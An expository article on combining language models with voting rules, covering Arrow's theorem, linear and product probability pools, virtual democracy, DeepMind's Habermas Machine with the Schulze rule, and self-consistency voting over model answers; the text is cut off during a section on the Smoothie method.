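# Combining language models with voting methods and predicting preferences over text

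## How voting rules, probability averages and language models work

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgements into one collective decision. It took shape in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to pick a winner from more than two candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951, when he asked what any voting system could achieve rather than examining systems one by one. A language model is a program that predicts text, one small piece at a time. Since about 2022, researchers have joined the two subjects by combining the outputs of several models into one text, and by using models to predict what people would think of texts they have not seen, so that a program can choose or write a text on their behalf.

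Voting on text is awkward because the number of possible paragraphs is unlimited, whereas a city election has a handful of candidates. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that it is hard even to define the options, which could be a few responses sampled from a model, every response the model might give, or probability distributions over responses. They also argue that developers who train a model on ratings from many people are already aggregating those people's preferences, but in an opaque and possibly flawed way.

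### From the next token to a whole text

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most developers get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate this in *Large Language Models* with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On real English, the procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens. Different models often have different vocabularies, which makes them harder to combine.

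A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. In an illustrative example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the next token. If it draws "all", the probability of "the" coming next is 0.77, so the probability that the continuation begins "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

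The same multiplication gives the probability of a complete text of T tokens:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})\;p(\text{end}\mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$$

The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. Without it, the product would be the probability that the model's output begins with these words, whatever came after them. A hundred tokens with probability one half each have a joint probability of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹, so in practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying such small numbers. The formula works for any text, including one that a person or another model wrote, so a language model can score other candidates in a vote as well as write its own.

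Everything in the context shifts these probabilities, including the prompt, which is the text a user supplies to get the model to do something. Developers usually put a system prompt before the user's prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the system prompt defines the model's role and sets the tone. One model given eight prompts that describe eight different people therefore produces eight different distributions over the same texts. An ensemble is several models, or one model given several prompts, whose outputs a program combines into one.

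### One election under four rules

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several rankings, scores or probability distributions into one result. The classical rules take rankings. Suppose eight ballots rank three texts, a, b and c:

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Plurality counts first places and ignores everything below them, so a and c tie on 3 while b has 2. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice, until one option has a majority. Here b drops out, both of its ballots go to c, and c wins 5 to 3. The Borda count awards points for every place, in this case 3, 2 and 1. Text a collects 3×3 + 2×1 + 3×2 = 17 points, c collects 16 and b 15, so a wins. (Many authors award 2, 1 and 0 instead, which lowers every total by the same amount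 and changes nothing.)

Condorcet's approach compares the options two at a time. On these ballots a beats b by 6 to 2, b beats c by 5 to 3, and c beats a by 5 to 3. An option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes is a Condorcet winner. This election has none because the majorities form a cycle. The cycle comes from combining the ballots, since each ballot is consistent on its own.

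Common voting rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. In *Voting Rules*, Procaccia and Singh (2026) describe an election with 100 voters and five options in which c is the Condorcet winner, but plurality elects a, the Borda count elects b and instant-runoff voting elects d. Some rules, such as the Schulze rule, always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and use another principle when there is not.

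The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the probability of a cycle when every ranking is equally likely. With five options and seven voters, it is 21.5 percent. Adding voters raises it only to 25.1 percent, but adding options raises it towards certainty. Real voters' rankings are much less scattered, and the most thorough survey of actual elections found that cycles typically did not occur, although the records rarely show what voters thought of every pair. The increase with the number of options is a concern for texts, because there is no natural limit on how many texts could be options.

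### Arrow's theorem

The four rules disagree, so it is natural to look for a better one. Arrow wrote down five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, here as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every logically possible combination of ballots.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is complete and transitive, so it contains no cycles.
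- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the individuals rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: no individual's strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are two or more individuals and three or more options. Head-to-head majority voting fails only the ordering condition, as it does on the eight ballots, while copying one voter's ballot fails only non-dictatorship.

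The same election shows that the Borda count fails independence. If the two voters who rank b > c > a swap their top two choices and submit c > b > a, five ballots still rank c above a and three still rank a above c. Yet the Borda totals become 18 for c, 17 for a and 13 for b, so the winner changes from a to c. Plurality fails on the same swap, since the tie between a and c becomes a 5 to 3 win for c. Removing b from the ballot also reverses the original Borda result, because c beats a head to head. When the candidates are texts, a person or program decides which drafts go on the ballot, and including a draft that finishes last can change which of the others wins.

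The swap also shows that a voting method without independence can reward dishonest ballots. Those two voters prefer c to a, so they gain by submitting c > b > a even if b is their true favourite. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, under natural assumptions, no voting method can guarantee honest ballots.

Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson of Arrow's result to be that a rule for rankings must give up some independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many usable rules remain, each with its own drawbacks. Another approach is to restrict the ballots. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. With three options, single-peakedness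 means that the middle one never comes last. In the election above, each text comes last on somebody's ballot, so the preferences are not single-peaked.

A third response, championed by the economist Amartya Sen, is to collect more than rankings. A utility is a number that expresses how good an option is for someone, so it records strength of preference. Suppose the three a > b > c voters value the texts at 1, 0.9 and 0, while everyone else gives their first choice 1, their second 0.2 and their last 0. The ballots don't change, but total utility is 4.7 for b, 3.6 for a and 3.4 for c. Text b, which came last under both plurality and the Borda count, is far ahead because three people like it almost as much as their favourite. This requires the strong assumption that 0.9 for one person means the same as 0.9 for another. Arrow thought that such comparisons between people have no meaning. A language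 model can output a utility for any person and any text, but that doesn't put the numbers on a common scale.

### Averaging and multiplying probabilities

Probabilities also carry more information than rankings, and there are two standard ways to pool them. Let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the distributions of K models and let $w_1,\dots,w_K$ be positive weights that sum to one. The linear pool, or mixture, is the weighted average:

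$$P_{\text{lin}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(x)$$

The product pool, which statisticians call the logarithmic pool, is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$P_{\text{prod}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)^{w_k},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x')^{w_k}$$

Suppose two models with equal weight assign probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) to three possible answers. The linear pool averages these to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The product pool takes their geometric means, (0, 0.4, 0), and rescales them to (0, 1, 0). Both pools rank the middle answer first, but only the product pool makes it certain. Under the product pool, unlike the linear pool, any one model can eliminate an answer by giving it zero probability, however high the other models' probabilities are. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025)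 describes this as a veto.

The linear pool meets a condition similar to Arrow's independence condition. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, its pooled probability for an outcome depends only on the probabilities that the members assign to that outcome. The product pool violates this condition by rescaling, which raised the middle answer from 0.4 to 1 solely because of zeros assigned to other answers. Averaging can meet the condition without a dictator because its inputs are numbers on a shared scale, not just rankings. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), linear pools are the only pools of proper probabilities that meet it and also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged.

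The correct pooling rule depends on what the reported probabilities mean. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider two reports, 0.3 and 0.8, on one yes-or-no question. Averaging them gives 0.55. The product pool, which takes the geometric mean of the odds (3/7 and 4), gives 0.57. Multiplying the odds without taking a root gives 0.63. Averaging is right when the reports describe alternative cases of which only one applies, such as two readings of an ambiguous question. Multiplying the odds is right when the reports rest on independent evidence and both started from even odds. The product pool is right when both reports repeat the same evidence, among other cases. If both reports are 0.8, averaging and the product pool each give 0.8, but multiplying the odds gives 0.94, which is too confident if both models learned the fact from the same web page.

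Language models add a complication, because a program can pool whole texts or pool one token at a time. Imagine one model that almost always writes "red apple" and another that almost always writes "green pear". Averaging over whole texts gives each phrase a probability of about one half. Now average token by token. The first token is "red" or "green" with equal chance. Suppose it is "red". The second model would hardly ever have begun that way, but it still supplies a distribution for what comes next, and if that distribution favours "pear", then "red pear" becomes as likely as "red apple". Half of the output consists of phrases that neither model would have written. Most systems pool by token all the same. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain why: exact pooling of whole texts is generally intractable, since the set of possible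 strings is infinite. (Their experiments, which approximate it, favour products over averages.)

### Finding a right answer and settling a disagreement

There are two different reasons to aggregate votes, and this arithmetic is the same for both. Sometimes the voters are fallible judges of a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on the vote, such as whether a proof is valid or which drug interacts with another. Voting theorists call this the epistemic approach. At other times the voters are people who want different things, or models that stand in for those people, and there is no correct answer to find. Theorists call this the procedural approach, in which the fairness of the method has to justify the result.

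If the eight ballots described earlier come from eight models, and exactly one of a, b and c is the right answer to a mathematics problem, then the cycle is noise. It is then sensible to look for the answer that most probably produced this pattern of errors, which depends on how the models err. H. Peyton Young showed that under one account of voters' mistakes, the Borda count gives the best estimate of the top option, which would favour a. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority choosing between two options becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters err independently and each is right more than half the time. Anyone can check a method for such problems against an answer key. If eight residents cast the same ballots over three statements about a new road, there is no answer key and the cycle accurately describes what the residents want, so someone has to choose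 a rule and defend it as fair.

The right design depends on the purpose. It makes sense to give more accurate judges more weight, but among citizens unequal weights violate anonymity, the requirement that swapping two voters' ballots leave the result unchanged. If two of eight models dissent on a sum, they are probably mistaken and ignoring them does little harm, whereas two of eight residents who dissent about the road are a quarter of the population. The purpose also matters in the product pool, where a single zero vetoes an answer. A zero from a faulty model can eliminate the correct answer, but a zero on behalf of a resident may be an objection that the group ought to respect.

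Work with language models often involves both predicting preferences and combining them. Preference extrapolation means predicting how a person would rate or rank a text they have not seen, based on what they have already said. This prediction has a right answer, because a researcher can show the person the text and ask, but there is no right answer for how to combine eight such predictions into one statement. A system could therefore predict every resident's preferences perfectly and still treat the residents unfairly, or apply a sound voting rule to ballots they would never have cast.

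## Voting on group statements with predicted votes, 2018 to 2024

Virtual democracy applies a voting rule to predicted votes, because people can't vote every time a computer has to make a decision. Its designers ask each stakeholder to judge some example cases, fit a model of that person's preferences to the answers, and use the model to predict how the person would vote on a new case. The early systems chose among options described by a few numbers. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind extended the idea to written statements, using language models to draft the statements and predict the votes.

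### Virtual democracy

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, considered a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one group or another (the conference version appeared in 2018). Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two such outcomes. It held 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, including how many victims there are of each of 20 types and whether they were crossing legally. The system learns a weight for each number and each voter. If x and y are the lists for two outcomes and $\beta_i$ is voter i's list of weights, then the probability that voter i prefers x is

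$$\Pr(x\succ_i y)=\Phi\big(\beta_i^{\top}(x-y)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two outcomes have equal weighted totals, the probability is one half. If x is ahead by 1, it is 84 percent.

Running 1.3 million models would take a car too long in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model. They proved that when this model generates the votes, plurality, the Borda count and many other common voting rules all accept the option with the highest average total as a winner. The choice among these rules therefore doesn't matter, but only because the averaging already determines how one person's preferences are traded off against another's. The averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because every voter's model has the same amount of random noise and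 consistent answers therefore produce larger weights.

The averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over votes simulated from the individual models in 98.2 percent of tests with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with the individual models, but the tests didn't measure how well those models match real people, who had supplied only about 14 choices each. In a simulation where the true preferences were known, 30 choices per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4 percent.

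*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried virtual democracy on a smaller, more practical problem. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The researchers built 23 personal models, for donors, volunteers, staff of recipient organisations and the nonprofit's dispatch staff. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of hypothetical recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and several other factors. The researchers then fitted the same kind of weights as in the Moral Machine study.

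Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When they saw both models side by side, ten chose the learned one and five chose their own rules. Fourteen participants completed a test on 50 new comparisons. The learned models matched their choices 83 percent of the time on average, but only 56 percent of the time for one participant.

When a donation arrives, each model ranks every eligible recipient and the Borda count combines the rankings. A human dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice. All but one of the participants who discussed how to weight the groups thought the weights should be unequal. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors, and the researchers used those weights.

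The researchers ran the algorithm on the records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality among recipients with the Gini index, which is 0 when all receive the same number of donations and 100 when one receives everything. The index was 68 under the human dispatchers, 42 under the algorithm and 32 when a program picked recipients at random. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 percent instead of 18.3 percent, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The simulation could not test whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

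The models could rank every recipient because 412 Food Rescue had a list of 380. The Moral Machine system doesn't need a list, but each of its options has to be a combination of the same 23 numbers. A paragraph on whether to lower the voting age doesn't fit either format. A system for voting on paragraphs therefore has to write the options itself and predict what each person will think of them from the wording of each paragraph.

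### Training a model to write for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used language models for both jobs. They started with 152 handwritten questions about British public policy, such as whether to tax sugary drinks, had a model generate more, and removed unsuitable ones, which left 2,922. In total, 3,211 people in the UK, divided into 746 small groups, wrote short opinions on these questions.

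The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, by training it further on selected examples. Given a question and a group's opinions, the model drafted statements that the group might accept. The members rated each draft's quality and their agreement with it, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Drafts with an average quality rating of 6 or more became training examples for the next version of the model. The researchers did not select drafts by agreement at this stage because they wanted the model to keep producing a variety of positions.

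The researchers used the agreement ratings to train a second model, a reward model, which outputs a score for a text. It took the question, a person's opinion and one statement, and scored how much that person would agree with the statement. Each person had rated six statements, which gives up to 15 pairs, and the model learned to predict which statement in each pair the person had rated higher. The researchers went through the cycle of drafting, rating and training twice.

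In the finished system, the writer produces 16 drafts and the reward model scores each one for every member. A social welfare function, which turns the members' utilities into a single number for the group, then picks the best draft. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such functions. For utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$,

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

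The parameter α sets how much the function penalises inequality. At α = 0 the function is the ordinary average. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so its limit, the geometric mean, replaces it. The geometric mean ranks drafts in the same order as Nash welfare, the product of the utilities. As α grows without limit, the function approaches egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off member.

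Suppose the predicted agreement of five members is 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 for one draft, and 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5 for another. The average would pick the first draft (6 against 5.6), but the product (5,400 against 4,802) and the minimum (5 against 2) would both pick the second.

The main experiments used the average. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla more than 70 percent of the time. The full system also did better than the fine-tuned model writing a single draft with no selection, by a small but statistically significant margin. In about half of the discussions, the members began on different sides of the question. In 40.8 percent of those, at least one of the system's statements won some degree of agreement from everyone.

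The team also had people rate the statements alongside the other members' original opinions. Participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65 percent of the time. The comparison is weak because nobody had written those opinions to win over a group.

A better test checked whether the statements reflected the particular group or were agreeable to anyone. The researchers secretly left one or two of the five opinions out of the prompt. The people whose opinions they left out agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the others did, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on what the members had written.

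The experiment gave little guidance on which welfare function to use, because optimising Nash or egalitarian welfare instead of the average made no detectable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the least satisfied member. The researchers point out that optimising the average already raised the lowest rating in the group. Another possible reason is that 16 drafts from one writer don't differ enough for the functions to often select different ones.

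### The Habermas Machine

The same group's next system, the Habermas Machine, is the best-known example of voting on text with predicted ballots. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them.

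The main change was from utilities to rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in a later paper about the system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that welfare functions depend on questionable comparisons of utility between people and may reward those who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. Exaggerating in this way does not affect a ranking.

A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

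1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The writer, a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, produces 16 draft group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system keeps the winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
6. The members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
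7. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
8. The system produces revised statements in the same way, this time using the critiques and the first winner as well as the original opinions.
9. The members rank the revised statements, and then choose between the best of them and the first winner.

The published article specifies only that members saw several statements. The figure of four comes from *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the article's supplement. To get four winners, the writer produces 64 drafts in each round, and members read only the winners. If the reward model mispredicts a member's preferences, the group may never see a draft it would have liked, although real ballots still decide among the four that members read. The election also chooses only among finished drafts, whereas later methods choose token by token.

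The reward model is much smaller than the writer, with 1.4 billion parameters. It gives each statement s a score r(s) for each member, and the researchers trained it on real rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$\Pr(s\succ t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(t)-r(s)}}$$

Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a draft that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance. The system predicts each member's ballot by sorting the drafts by their scores for that member. The team also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, to predict the rankings without special training, and it did significantly worse than the reward model.

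### The Schulze rule

When there is no Condorcet winner, the Schulze rule compares chains of pairwise victories. Suppose five members rank four statements. Two submit a > b > c > d, and the other three submit b > c > d > a, c > d > a > b and d > a > b > c. The table gives the number of members who prefer the row statement to the column statement.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 4 | 3 | 2 |
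| **b** | 1 | – | 4 | 3 |
| **c** | 2 | 1 | – | 4 |
| **d** | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

Every statement loses to some other, so there is no Condorcet winner. Statement d beats a by 3 to 2, but a beats b, b beats c and c beats d, each by 4 to 1. These last three victories form a chain from a to d. The strength of a chain is the support for its weakest victory, so this one has strength 4. The only chain from d back to a is the direct victory, with strength 3. The Schulze rule therefore places a above d.

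The same comparison puts a above b and c. Chains of strength 4 lead from a to each of them, and every chain back to a ends with d's victory over a, which has strength 3. So a wins, and the rule in effect discards the narrowest majority in the cycle.

LessWrong's explainer gives two reasons for choosing this rule. It resists strategic voting, and it is independent of clones. Clones are options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other. Independence means that adding a clone of an option can't change whether that option or one of its clones wins. This matters when one model writes all the drafts, because many of them will be nearly identical.

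Under plurality, clones (near-copies of a statement) split the vote. If three members each put a different copy of one statement first, two members who agree on another statement can outvote them. Under the Borda count, clones can instead help the statement they copy. Suppose three members prefer y to x, two prefer x to y, and the model then adds x′, a slightly worse copy of x. The ballots become y > x > x′ three times and x > x′ > y twice. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, x gets 7 points and y gets 6, so x wins although a majority prefers y. The Schulze rule still elects y, which beats both x and x′ by 3 to 2. The example also illustrates an objection researchers raised in 2026, that a bare majority can get its way however strongly the others object.

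### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments that tested the Habermas Machine and collected its training data involved 5,734 people in all. One experiment compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, the researchers picked one member at random as the mediator, trained them to write group statements, and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The mediators were not professionals. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent of the time. They also agreed more with the machine's statements and rated their quality higher.

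The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, and length affected people's ratings. After an adjustment for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements. A separate group of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The human mediators had no critique stage, so the experiment compared only first statements. The mediators were also briefly trained amateurs, so the machine's modest advantage doesn't establish that it would beat a skilled mediator. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the humans took several minutes.

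Tessler, Evans and colleagues tested the parts of the system on three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants. They report that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 percent of cases. People might favour a revision simply because it comes later and they have put work into it. To check this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. These participants ranked that version's statements higher.

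### Division within groups

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five scores 20 if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1 and 100 if it is unanimous.

Across the three sets of groups, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such move in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent in the first set, and by similar amounts in the other two.

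In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and group agreement did not change, so seeing other views was not enough to produce the effect. The mediator might not have to be a machine, however, because the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where human mediators had beaten the machine.

A higher score can mean that both sides met in the middle or that the minority gave way. Tessler and colleagues found movement in both directions, but more towards the majority. The side that began as the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Merely reading more statements that leaned towards the majority did not predict who would move that way. Asked directly, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60.3 percent.

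### Influence of minority opinions

To measure how much each side influenced the group statements, the researchers used a text encoder, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. For every question, they encoded one sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They located each opinion and each group statement along this line, then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions needed to explain where the group statement fell.

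Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority criticises it, and the system adjusts the text. Critiques therefore seem to be an effective way for a minority to change the wording.

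The measure is rough, though. A position on the line accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed or disagreed. The measure also describes the text, not the minority's reaction to it. A statement can move towards the dissenters' position and still leave out the one point they consider essential.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For one experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments, and group agreement rose again. *The Almost Intelligent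 Revolution*, a 2026 paper, mistakenly describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.

Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could check whether opinions in separate groups shifted in the same direction. They found some evidence that they did on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. The evidence was weaker for shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero emissions. Opinions on Brexit did not shift. The researchers also tested whether biased statements had caused the shifts and found no significant relationship, which doesn't rule out a small effect.

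The assembly also lacked the expert testimony and fact-finding of a normal citizens' assembly. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if members are misinformed, their group statement may be wrong. The team did not test groups of more than five. They suggest that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once, but it is much harder to write a statement that a thousand people can accept than one that five can.

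### Later work and criticism

Research from 2025 and 2026 has questioned whether people want such a mediator and whether consensus is the right goal. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which information about AI made people less willing to take part in a deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The DeepMind experiments could not detect this reluctance because everyone in them had already agreed to take part.

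According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to communicate as they choose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), examined the idea of deliberative democracy built into the Habermas Machine, including the assumptions behind its training data, its target and its voting rule. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection to consensus, arguing that a group statement can set out a range of opinions and that members may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement.

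Tessler and colleagues (2026) present the voting rule as a visible setting that designers could change, for instance to give minorities more weight. They also ask whether AI mediation could ease the trade-off that the political scientist James Fishkin described among broad participation, political equality and careful deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human effort as a remaining bottleneck, because a machine can combine thousands of opinions but people still have to read the statements, write critiques and return for each round. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would save them that work but make the outcome depend much more on how well a model can predict what they would have said.

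## Choosing and merging whole answers from several models, from 2022

The Habermas Machine chooses among finished drafts on behalf of a group of people. From 2022, other researchers chose among finished answers simply to get better ones from language models. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of combining models by when the combining happens. A program can pick a model before any of them answers, combine the models' probabilities while they generate text, or wait until the answers are complete. The last approach is closest to an election because it produces a fixed list of candidates.

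### Taking the most frequent answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put the same question to one model many times and kept the most frequent answer. Their prompts made the model write out its reasoning first. Because the program draws tokens at random, each run produces different reasoning and sometimes a different answer. A parser then discards the reasoning and keeps what follows the words "The answer is". If the parsed answers are $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the method returns

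$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$ is 1 if the i-th answer is a and 0 otherwise. Most papers call this majority voting, but the winner only needs more votes than any other answer, so the rule is plurality.

Voting over 40 samples per question raised the score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and that of UL2, a much weaker model, from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. With more samples, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. Voting therefore helps when the right answer is the most common but not the only one, and hurts when a wrong answer is the most common. These scores are now out of date. Chen, Ji and colleagues report in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, roughly a seventieth of PaLM's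 size, gets 91.5 percent on GSM8K with a single answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the generated text. Raw probability shrinks with every token, so this favours short reasoning, and PaLM scored 59.9 percent. Correcting for length raised the score to 74.1, almost the same as the unweighted vote, because the corrected probabilities were all similar. Averaging the corrected weights for each answer, instead of adding them, cut the score to 22.1. Averaging lets an answer that appears once beat one that appears thirty times, so the drop shows that nearly all the useful information was in the number of votes.

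Weighting each model by its past reliability is more useful. In *DarkForest* (2026), this weighting raised accuracy from 53.0 to 56.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and from 65.0 to 66.6 percent on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks. The full system, which adds a coordinator, reached 58.4 and 68.0 percent, respectively.

Generating forty samples takes about forty times as much computation as generating one. *EMS* (2026) reduces the computation needed for voting among several models by running them one after another and stopping when the remaining votes can't change the result, for example when five of nine models have given the same answer.

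Counting votes only works if equivalent answers are written the same way. Even arithmetic answers need some preparation. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) describes removing formatting and converting number words to digits, so that "twelve" and "12" count as the same answer. The method fails on free text because forty paragraphs of advice will almost always be forty different strings with one vote each. Wang and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, and noted that extending it would require some measure of whether two texts agree.

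### Choosing the answer most like the others

One repair is to replace exact matches with degrees of similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, gave each sampled answer $s_i$ a score equal to its total similarity to the others, and kept the answer with the highest score:

$$V(s_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\text{sim}(s_i,s_j)$$

If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this picks the same winner as plurality. For code, the researchers measured similarity with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Their method, Agent-Forest, raised GPT-3.5's score on a set of programming problems from 67 to 73 percent with 40 samples, and Llama 2 70B's from 24 to 33 percent.

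BLEU compares wording rather than meaning, so "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" would raise each other's scores because they share most of their words. The method also rejects a correct answer that is unlike the rest. Nearly identical answers raise one another's totals, so the method lacks the protection against clones that the Schulze rule gives the Habermas Machine.

Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, used similarity to estimate how good each model is without an answer key. A text encoder gives every answer a position in space, and the unknown ideal answer has a position too. A model's error $e$ is the expected squared distance between its answer and the ideal one. If the models' errors are independent and centred on zero, the expected squared distance $\delta_{12}$ between the answers of models 1 and 2 is $e_1+e_2$. Three models therefore give three equations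 with three unknowns, and the solution for the first model is

$$e_1=\tfrac12\left(\delta_{12}+\delta_{13}-\delta_{23}\right)$$

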